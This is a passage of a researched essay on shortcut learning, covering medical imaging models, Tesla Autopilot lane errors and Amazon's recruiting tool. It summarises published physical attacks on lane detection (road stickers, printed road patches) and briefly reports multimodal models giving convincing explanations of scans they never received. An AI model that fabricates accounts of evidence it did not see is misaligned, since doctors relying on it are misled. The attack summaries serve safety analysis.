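| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
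| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the internal test, but they did no better on the Indiana images. It is less certain whether the imbalance also made them worse there, because the Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for the balanced network.

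A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from ward or emergency patients in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the machine helped predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the difference between the images only when they looked through them by hand.

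Other results are more favourable to X-ray models. In Zech and colleagues' own study, networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on X-rays from that hospital, although the Indiana set was small and could have hidden a moderate drop. *CheXternal* (2021) took eight models trained on Stanford images and tested them on 420 X-rays from NIH, and none did significantly worse than radiologists. This compares the models with radiologists rather than with their own results at Stanford, and harder images would lower the radiologists' scores too, but it shows that a model doesn't necessarily fail at a new hospital.

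*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models performed consistently well within each of four public collections, but much worse when tested on a different collection. The drops were largest on a measure that depends on how many flagged images are true cases. This measure also varies with how common a disease is and how each collection defines it, so shortcuts are only one possible cause of the drops.

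### Collapsed lungs with the drain already in place

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain.

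The radiologist then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one and 0.87 overall. (If both groups had been compared with the same patients without a collapsed lung, the overall figure should have been about 0.91, so the calculations probably used different comparison groups.) The overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and the network did worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

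The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network looked for drains, because doctors may leave small collapses without a drain, and these are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides some evidence that models use this shortcut. Models for collapsed lungs had performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. They concluded that reliance on drains explained a large part of the difference between the sexes. Balancing for drains may also have balanced the severity of the collapses, though, so an experiment that edited drains out of the images would provide stronger evidence.

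External validation is a poor safeguard against this kind of shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains could pass a test at a new hospital but miss untreated patients in its emergency department. Zech and colleagues had already warned that models that rely on common medical practice might generalise well and still have little clinical use.

### COVID-19 images from one place and the rest from another

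Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few X-rays of infected patients were available, so many researchers combined the ones they could find with older collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. Their COVID-19 images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. Their negative images came from the NIH collection, which ends in 2015. A model could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of the left-right markers, to tell positive from negative images almost perfectly.

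They also built a second dataset that looked safer because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. For networks trained on one dataset, the AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out images to 0.76 on the other dataset. For networks trained on the other, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Both sets of networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

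The Spanish data were less uniform than they seemed. The negative images came from one hospital and the COVID-19 images from several, over different periods. According to DeGrave and colleagues' summary of the dataset, 58.1% of the COVID-19 images but only 4.7% of the negative ones were taken with the beam passing from front to back, a view common for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department.

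DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Performance also did not improve when they counted an outside image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the drop was probably not due to a difference in what the labels meant.

They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while the estimate for the positive image fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Because this test used a single pair of images, it shows that a marker can greatly change the network's estimate, but not how often this happens.

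The networks made some use of the lungs, since the maps of influential pixels sometimes highlighted them. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. About half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and some of the rest could have come from cues that both datasets shared, such as the patient's position. The role of the shared cues is an inference, because they did not measure how much those cues contributed.

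*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three COVID-19 models with AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled from several sources. All three did much worse on other data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together.

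One model that kept its performance on data from other sources had a much less impressive initial score. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the hospital system that supplied the training data, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. At its fixed threshold, the model caught only about half of the infected patients. If 0.8 is close to the best a model can do at detecting COVID-19 from a chest X-ray, an AUC of 0.99 should have raised the suspicion that a model was using shortcuts.

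These models probably did little direct harm. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's computer science school, DeGrave said clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals mostly relied on laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### A hip-fracture model that lost its skill

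Moving a model to a new hospital changes many things at once. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) stayed within one hospital system and changed which patients they compared. They had 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had records of each patient's age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and of the scanner used, the department that ordered the image and whether the order was urgent.

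One image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only the hospital's records of how the scan was ordered and taken, and no image, reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve that result. The same kind of image model could also identify the scanner almost perfectly.

To find out what the fracture model relied on, the researchers paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with the fracture-free image whose patient and hospital records were most similar. If the model had learned to detect fractures, it should still have been able to tell the two groups apart.

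| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing. The 95% confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have had at most a little real skill. Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would have missed almost all of the problem.

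This is good evidence that the model predicted fractures indirectly, from the kind of patient and the way the hospital had handled the case. The researchers matched many variables together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. The choice of scanner is irrelevant to whether a bone is broken, but age and a recent fall are real risk factors, so some of what the model used was medically sensible, even though it wasn't the fracture itself.

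The experiment also doesn't show that deep learning can't find fractures, because this model was weak. The researchers used little computation on each model so they could train and compare many. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers. A simple statistical model made the prediction from those numbers. A thin fracture line could easily have disappeared along the way. The training set also contained only 572 fracture images.

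Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on a stronger network that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network first located the hip joint and then processed it at much higher resolution. It had also been trained on more fractures, with more carefully checked labels. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict. Still, a network that processes the relevant part of the image at high resolution and trains on enough examples seems to depend much less on the scanner.

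### Do pretrained models sort images by hospital?

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain on a broad collection of images and then adapt to particular tasks. In pathology, such a model turns an image of a tissue sample into a long list of numbers. Ideally, images of the same tumour type would get similar lists, whichever laboratory prepared the samples. But laboratories use different stains and scanners, so images from the same laboratory may get similar lists instead.

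De Jong and colleagues tested ten public models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). They used the 50 nearest neighbours of each image to compare the influence of cancer type with that of the medical centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had a ratio above one, meaning that cancer type had more influence than the centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the models.

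The errors in classifying cancers also followed a pattern, in which images from the same centre but of a different cancer type misled the classifier. The centre therefore affected diagnoses as well as the arrangement of the images.

Kömen and colleagues extended this work in PathoROB, a benchmark published in 2026. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that robustness scores for 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. These scores appear to be on a different scale from the earlier ratio, so a score below one does not mean that the centre outweighs the biology. The spread suggests that some models are far less affected than others, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Correcting for differences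 in staining and between batches of images reduced the problem but did not eliminate the drops in performance across centres.

Some pretrained models organise images by hospital more than by disease, but not all do. Most of the ten models in the first study did, while the later results vary widely, though the hospital had some influence on every model tested. A hospital that adapts one of these models also takes on that influence and may not test for it. In a 2026 review of 705 studies that adapted medical foundation models, Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173.

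### Answering questions about a missing image

General-purpose multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can answer written questions about a scan without task-specific training. This gives them another possible shortcut, since they may be able to guess the answer from the question alone.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six leading models from the time of GPT-5 on six medical benchmarks. The models often chose the right answer even when the researchers removed the image. In one example, a model was still right after they also shuffled the answer options. Some models gave different answers after trivial changes to the wording, and some produced convincing explanations of images they had never received.

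The test shows that a benchmark score can overstate how well a model reads scans, as tests of the skin classifiers with the lesion hidden also showed. It doesn't show that a model ignores an image when it has one. Some correct answers without an image aren't suspicious, because guessing is right a fifth of the time on a question with five options, and a case history may legitimately point to one diagnosis. The invented explanations are more worrying, because a doctor might take a detailed description of a shadow on the lung as proof that the model had used the scan.

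Much stronger models have appeared since, so the error rates from 2025 are a poor guide to how current models perform. But higher scores alone don't show that the problem is gone, because Gu and colleagues found that newer models could be at least as brittle as older ones.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested both general and medically adapted models on chest X-rays and found that a good average could hide very poor performance on particular findings. Faulty labels could produce the same pattern, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung. Poor performance hidden by a good average is the same kind of failure that chest drains exposed in 2019, although a model can fail on one finding without having learned a shortcut.

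### When the hospital is legitimate evidence

One could reply that a good diagnostician should take the hospital into account, because the same X-ray should lead to different conclusions where pneumonia is common and where it is rare. Suppose a shadow on the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. At Mount Sinai's recorded rate of 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has about an 84% chance of pneumonia. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, the chance is about 11%, so a model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them.

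The reply holds only if the difference in rates is real. Part of Mount Sinai's high rate probably was real, because most of its images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the X-ray department. Another part came from labelling images as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. In the assembled COVID-19 datasets, the difference came almost entirely from how researchers had collected the images.

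The disease rate also has to stay the same, or someone has to update it. A model that has learned to associate one scanner with sick patients will be wrong when the hospital moves that scanner to an outpatient clinic. Giving the model the current rate as a separate number, which staff can check and change, is safer than letting it infer the rate from the image. Within a single hospital, the overall rate is the same for every patient, so it can't help identify which patients are more likely to be ill.

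Who makes the final decision also matters. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous system can benefit from using patient and hospital information, whether or not anyone knows that it does. But a radiologist who adjusts the software's score for the patient's age and history may count the same evidence twice, as in the example of the doctor and the ruler.

They simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient records as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. With hospital records included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Counting the information shared by the image and the records twice can leave that ranking almost unchanged while making the probabilities far too extreme.

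A chest drain meets some of these conditions better than a scanner does. It is strong evidence of a collapsed lung at any hospital, even when the equipment changes. But doctors insert the drain only after they have diagnosed the collapsed lung, so it can't help identify undiagnosed patients.

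## How driver-assistance systems misread lane markings

When a driver-assistance system misjudges the road, the car starts to turn at once, and the driver may have only seconds to notice. A doctor using a model to read X-rays usually sees the result before anything happens to the patient.

Lane centering steers a car to keep it between the lane lines the system detects. Systems that combine it with automatic speed control, such as Tesla's Autopilot, count as partial automation, or "Level 2" on the industry's scale. The driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over.

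### From camera image to steering wheel

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides a typical system into three steps. First, a front camera films the road. Next, software crops each frame to the area where the lane normally appears, and a neural network marks points along the lane lines. Finally, a curve-fitting program joins the points into a left line and a right line. Lane lines change little from one frame to the next, so many networks also use earlier frames to steady their estimates.

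Next, the software plans a path, typically halfway between the two lines, and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Finally, the car turns its wheels towards that angle at a limited rate. In the system that Sato and colleagues tested, the angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second.

The later steps do not correct the network's mistakes. If the network places the left line six feet too far to the left, the halfway point moves three feet to the left and the car follows it.

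The limit on steering protects against brief errors. Sato and colleagues calculated that a single bad frame would move a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. An error has to last for many frames to take a car out of its lane. A faded line or a misleading mark can cause an error that lasts this long because it stays in view as the car approaches. Once the car begins to turn, the camera also points further towards the wrong path, which may make the error harder to correct.

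Failing to detect a lane line is often less dangerous than detecting the wrong one. When Tesla's lane-centering function, Autosteer, lacks adequate sensor data, it displays a message that it is temporarily unavailable, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). If the driver does not respond to the alerts, the car slows down in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. But if the network detects the wrong line with high confidence, nothing prompts the software to issue a warning. The car keeps steering, and the driver notices the error only from the car's movement.

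### The crash at Mountain View

The NTSB's report describes such an error. On 23 March 2018, at 9:27 a.m., a 38-year-old software engineer was driving a Tesla Model X to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. The car was in the second lane from the left, and the leftmost lane was about to split off as an exit.

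A widening triangle of pavement, called a gore, separated the two lanes. It began where a solid white line split in two and ended about 630 feet later at a concrete barrier. Cars are not supposed to enter a gore, but this one had no stripes or chevrons between its two white lines, so it looked much like a lane.

The white line between the Tesla's lane and the gore was worn and faded along the first half of the gore. The line on the far side of the gore was easier to see.

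The car's own log gives its movements second by second.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the crash cushion | Speed | Steering wheel angle | Distance to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 654 feet | 64.2 mph | 1.6° left | 84 feet |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | 64.1 mph | 5.6° left | 82 feet |
| 4.9 | 466 feet | 63.1 mph | 0.8° left | 80 feet |
| 3.9 | 375 feet | 61.9 mph | 0.3° right | none detected |
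| 2.9 | 284 feet | 62.4 mph | 1.1° right | none detected |
| 1.9 | 190 feet | 65.3 mph | 1.0° right | none detected |
| 0.9 | 92 feet | 68.4 mph | 3.8° left | none detected |
| 0 | 0 feet | 70.8 mph | not recorded | not recorded |

About six seconds before the impact, Autosteer turned the car left towards the gore. Two seconds later, the car was fully inside the gore and roughly centred between its two lines. The system no longer detected the slower car it had been following, so the cruise control began to accelerate towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The Tesla hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph. The driver had neither braked nor steered, and he died in hospital that afternoon.

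The car's other safety functions did not help. Tesla had designed the forward-collision warning and the automatic brakes to detect vehicles, not roadside barriers. Autosteer also sensed small turning forces on the wheel to check whether the driver was holding it. But at that speed, on a divided highway with a car ahead, it gave its first alert only after three minutes without any such force, and the car took less than six seconds to reach the barrier.

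An attentive driver would probably have had time to steer back. Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds as the average driver reaction time to a hazard, less than half the time available here. This driver had corrected the same kind of error before. In 15 days of data from his morning commutes, investigators found that Autosteer had steered left in what appeared to be the same area twice, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

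On the day of the crash, a strategy game was open in the foreground on the driver's phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations" and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. It also concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if California had promptly repaired the crash cushion, which another car had wrecked 11 days earlier.

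### What investigators know about the network's mistake

The NTSB established that Autosteer, not the driver, began the turn, that it gave no alert, and that the vision software did not accurately predict the path of the lane. Investigators tried to find the exact reason but reported that it "is not known".

The best-known explanation comes from Tesla's engineers, who surmised that Autosteer had probably lost the lane line briefly, identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. This fits the state of the paint. It also fits the car's position in the gore, because a system that mistook the two white lines for the edges of a lane would have steered to the middle. But these are inferences from the car's behaviour, and the NTSB did not endorse either version as the cause.

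Autosteer also uses the position of the vehicle ahead, but the Tesla seems unlikely to have followed another car into the gore. A dashcam video shows the car ahead continuing in its lane while the Tesla drove through the gore. The lack of chevrons probably did not matter either, since Tesla told the NTSB that the software installed at the time would have behaved the same way with them.

The sun is harder to rule out because investigators could not determine how it affected the camera. It was about 6 degrees to the left of the camera's direction and 26 degrees above the horizon. For a person, this caused only minor glare, and the lines were easy to see.

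The two earlier incidents suggest that something about the place repeatedly misled the software. The faded line would explain this, but so would the layout of the junction. The morning sun would too, because the driver passed at about the same time each day.

The crash therefore counts as a perception error, although a learned shortcut, such as treating the brightest line as the edge of the lane, may have caused it. A counterfactual test, such as running the same software on the recorded images with the faded line digitally repainted, could provide evidence. The NTSB refers only to the "vision system's processing software", but MIT Technology Review and Sato and colleagues say that Autopilot uses a neural network to detect lanes.

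Tesla changed the software after the crash. From June 2018, the car immediately alerted drivers if it detected unusual lane lines while their hands were off the wheel. The alert is a sensible response to confident errors, but it works only if the software recognises that the lines are unusual. The NTSB could not say whether the changes would have prevented the crash.

### Three stickers on the road

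A year later, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, showed they could cause a similar error on purpose. They first tried to make Autopilot miss real lane lines, but this proved difficult. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the lab concluded that lane recognition had "good robustness", presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly hidden lines.

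The researchers then tried to make Autopilot detect a lane that did not exist. They first added three small marks to a camera picture. The vision software recognised these as a lane "with a high degree of confidence", according to the lab's white paper, quoted in the Nexa mailing-list post *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. On a real road, three small stickers led a Tesla towards the oncoming lane. The car was a Model S 75, according to CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot*.

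The two results may be connected. A network that can complete a lane from a few worn fragments of paint will rarely miss a real line, but it may also detect a lane in stray marks. In the terms used for the medical classifiers, training it to be more sensitive may have made it less specific. According to Business Insider, the researchers considered leading a car in the wrong direction "sometimes more dangerous than making it fail to recognize the lane".

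Tencent Keen Security Lab's own summary of its research, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), includes Tesla's reply. Tesla called the test "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot" and added that drivers should always be prepared to do so. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was friendlier in public, calling the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual" (The Register, 2019).

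Tesla's objection had some merit, since the researchers had altered the road. Sato and colleagues note that the stickers were on a stretch without lane lines, where lane centering isn't meant to work. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also reports that experts considered the test outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. The lab's summary describes a demonstration and gives no success rate.

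The argument that a driver can easily override the system is weaker. The driver killed at Mountain View had overridden it twice before but did not do so the third time. Tesla instructed drivers not to use Autosteer on highways with faded or ambiguous markings. But they could turn it on wherever the software detected lane lines, and a driver on a daily commute is unlikely to check the markings at every exit.

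Some news coverage confused the stickers with another result from the same project, in which the researchers broke into a car's computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla said it had fixed the main weakness behind that attack with updates in 2017 and 2018. Those updates did not address the stickers, which could mislead a car that no one had broken into.

### Road patches and OpenPilot

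Sato and colleagues tested whether an attack would also work on roads with proper lane lines. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that reportedly performs about as well as Autopilot. They used a printed patch that looked like a dirty road repair and left the real lane lines visible.

The attack counted as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time. Leaving the lane takes a sideways movement of 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The attack succeeded in at least 78 (97.5%) of 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives. On average, the car left its lane in 0.9 seconds or less.

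This more seriously challenges the idea that the driver is a sufficient safeguard. At Mountain View, an attentive driver would have had several seconds to react. Here, a driver with average reactions would start to respond about 1.6 seconds after the car had left its lane, and at 65 mph the car would have travelled another 150 feet by then. On an empty road, the driver might still steer back without a collision.

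The researchers therefore tested for collisions separately. In a simulator, the attacked car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. A real car with automatic emergency braking switched on hit dummy obstacles in all ten runs. In the real-car runs, the researchers injected a trace of the attack into the car's system instead of using a patch on the road, so these runs show what happens once the software is misled but don't test whether a printed patch would mislead it in traffic.

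The researchers made other assumptions that favoured the attacker: the attacker knew exactly how the software worked and had already filmed the target road from the same model of car, and the victim drove at the speed limit with a clear road ahead. The main success rate came from recorded drives, so no car drove over a physical patch in those 80 scenarios. The attack also worked on other designs of lane-detection network, but its success rate may differ on Tesla's software or later versions of OpenPilot.

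### How often an ordinary road misleads a car

Staged attacks show that a wrong cue can be enough to steer a car out of its lane. They say little about how often this happens on ordinary roads, because that also depends on how common such cues are:

lane errors per mile = misleading cues per mile × share of those cues that the system follows.

An attack measures only how often a cue fools the system when it appears, and the cue is designed to make that rate as high as possible. To use invented numbers, suppose a pattern fools the system 97.5% of the time but occurs by chance only once in ten million miles. It would cause about one error every ten million miles. Badly worn markings at an exit that fool the system only 10% of the time, but occur once every thousand miles, would cause one error every 10,000 miles, or about a thousand times as many.

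Measuring how often lane centering fails on ordinary roads would require a survey that counts the worn exit markings, old paint and repairs a system encounters and records how it responds to each. Neither the high success rate of attacks on OpenPilot nor the rarity of malicious road patches provides that measurement.

By early 2020, the NTSB had investigated four crashes in which Autopilot was on. Only the Mountain View crash involved a wrong lane line. In two of the others, cars hit trucks crossing the road, and in the third, a car hit a parked fire engine. The sample is tiny and includes only crashes that the NTSB chose to investigate, but it shows that lane errors are not the only way such systems fail.

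### Full Self-Driving and opposing lanes

Tesla has since sold Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles turns and traffic lights. Despite the name, it is still a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise constantly.

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA (2025) listed 58 incidents among an estimated 2.88 million equipped cars. The incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, and many involved red lights. Eighteen complaints, two crash reports filed under a standing federal order and two media reports alleged that cars had entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite warning signs. Eleven reports concerned cars that went straight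 from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Some reports alleged more than one violation, so these numbers cannot be added up.

Some of the cars appeared to have moved into an opposing lane, giving the driver little warning or chance to intervene. If so, Tesla's earlier reply to Keen Security Lab is no more reassuring here than it was for the road patches.

By December the file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to a letter from NHTSA (2025) to Tesla. News of the investigation may have prompted more owners to complain, so the growth does not show that the software had got worse. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer the letter, according to EVMagz.

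These are allegations and questions, not findings. Electrek still described the case as open in March 2026. The case appears to have led to no recall or defect finding, although its status in late 2026 is unclear.

A separate NHTSA investigation, begun in October 2024, is further along. It concerns FSD in sun glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. Chakraborty (2026) reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the investigation now covers 3.2 million cars and that the agency must complete this stage before it can seek a recall. Electrek says that such analyses typically take up to 18 months, which would mean a result by about September 2027.

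This second case raises the same problem of confident errors, though it is not specifically about lane markings. NHTSA (2026) wants to know whether FSD can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver in time. A car that does not detect the deterioration will keep steering by whatever its network still finds in the image.

### "Engaged" does not mean "at fault"

Fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that a Tesla had crossed a highway median and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from federal records. The public versions of these records are redacted, so it is difficult to tell what the system did.

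When a car crosses a median with driver assistance on, the driver may have caused the movement, so the crash may not be comparable to the one in Mountain View. In one crash in Texas, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it FSD.

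When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot, it had counted 13 fatal crashes with 14 deaths. The investigation focused on how the system might weaken the driver's supervision, so these totals don't measure lane errors.

### Why there is no reliable crash rate

NHTSA's first document lists 58 incidents among 2.88 million equipped cars, or about one per 50,000 cars. This ratio doesn't measure the crash rate, because only 14 of the incidents were crashes, many owners may rarely use the system, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. A more useful denominator would be miles driven with FSD on. NHTSA asked Tesla for this figure, month by month, in its December letter.

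Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD is far safer than human driving. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA about a Reuters investigation that found the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading.

Even with the right mileage, comparing crash rates can be misleading. Suppose that people crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles in cities, and that a driver-assistance system is exactly as safe as they are in both settings. If people drive half their miles in each setting, they will have 2.5 crashes per million miles. If the system drives 90% of its miles on highways, it will have 1.3. It will look almost twice as safe as people, although it is no safer in either setting. Newer cars, better weather and different definitions of a crash can also distort the comparison.

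The crash rate of a supervised system measures the software and the driver together. The two earlier errors at Mountain View would not appear in crash statistics because the driver corrected them. A system could steer towards a barrier every week and still have an excellent crash record, as long as its drivers were paying attention. The number of driver interventions per mile would be a better measure of the software, although drivers also intervene when they don't need to.

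Even at a single place, the Mountain View exit, it is hard to compare Autopilot's crash rate with that of traffic overall. In the three years before the fatal crash, vehicles hit the exit's crash cushion at least five times. About 245,000 vehicles a day used that part of the highway in both directions, so if half were heading south, roughly one in 27 million hit the cushion. The same rate can't be calculated for Autopilot, because nobody has published how many cars passed the exit with it on. The two corrected errors in 15 days of one driver's data can't be used to estimate it, since investigators examined his car only because it had crashed.

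### Systems without a separate lane detector

Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that a network turns camera images into a driving path or steering command without a separate step for finding lane lines. Tesla describes recent versions of FSD this way. Such a network could in principle use cues other than paint, such as kerbs, parked cars and the movement of traffic, and so cope better with a worn line. It could also learn new shortcuts from those cues.

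There seems to be little independent evidence on which effect is larger. Sato and colleagues mention earlier attacks on end-to-end driving models, so removing the lane detector does not by itself remove the weakness. NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations covers every version of FSD, and its published counts do not separate newer designs from older ones.

End-to-end systems also make errors harder to diagnose. In the older design, an investigator with the right data could check whether the network had misplaced the lane line. When an end-to-end system turns into an oncoming lane, it may have misread the markings, or read them correctly and still chosen a bad path. For each crash, NHTSA has asked Tesla what the system detected, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map and what path the system planned. Those answers could show which of the reported violations began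 with a misread lane.

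## Amazon's recruiting tool and discrimination through proxies

Hiring software is harder to check than lane-detection software. An investigator can compare a detected lane line with the paint on the road, but nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Developers often have only the employer's past decisions to test hiring software against, and those may be discriminatory.

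The best-known case of discrimination by hiring software involves a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

### What Reuters reported

In 2014, Amazon began developing software to find promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. One of the five sources said colleagues wanted to give the tool 100 résumés and hire the top five.

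By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating men and women equally for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. The models gave little weight to common technical skills, perhaps because a skill that nearly every applicant lists is little help in ranking them. One source said the models instead favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

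Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but they could still have sorted people in other discriminatory ways. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but Dastin reported that the company did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if "evaluate" means making the decision. It is unclear whether any woman was turned down for a job because of the tool.

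### What remains unknown about the tool

Neither Amazon nor the five sources disclosed an error rate, the size of the penalty for the word "women's" or the number of people affected. The article also doesn't say what kind of model Amazon used. Each model could recognise about 50,000 terms, but a simple formula with one weight per term could do that, so the case may not be an example of deep learning.

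Some accounts of the case claim more than the evidence supports. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, write that Amazon announced it was abandoning the tool, but the news came from Reuters, and Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems. Goodman (2018), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, writes in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that the project ended after just a year because of the discrimination. Reuters gives a later date and adds that the tool worked poorly, often recommending unqualified people and returning results "almost at random".

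Amazon's tool therefore hardly looked accurate, unlike the skin and X-ray models, which had impressive test scores. A tool can be nearly useless at recognising good engineers and still give women lower scores on average. But the case is better evidence that a model can penalise words associated with women than that a high test score can hide discrimination.

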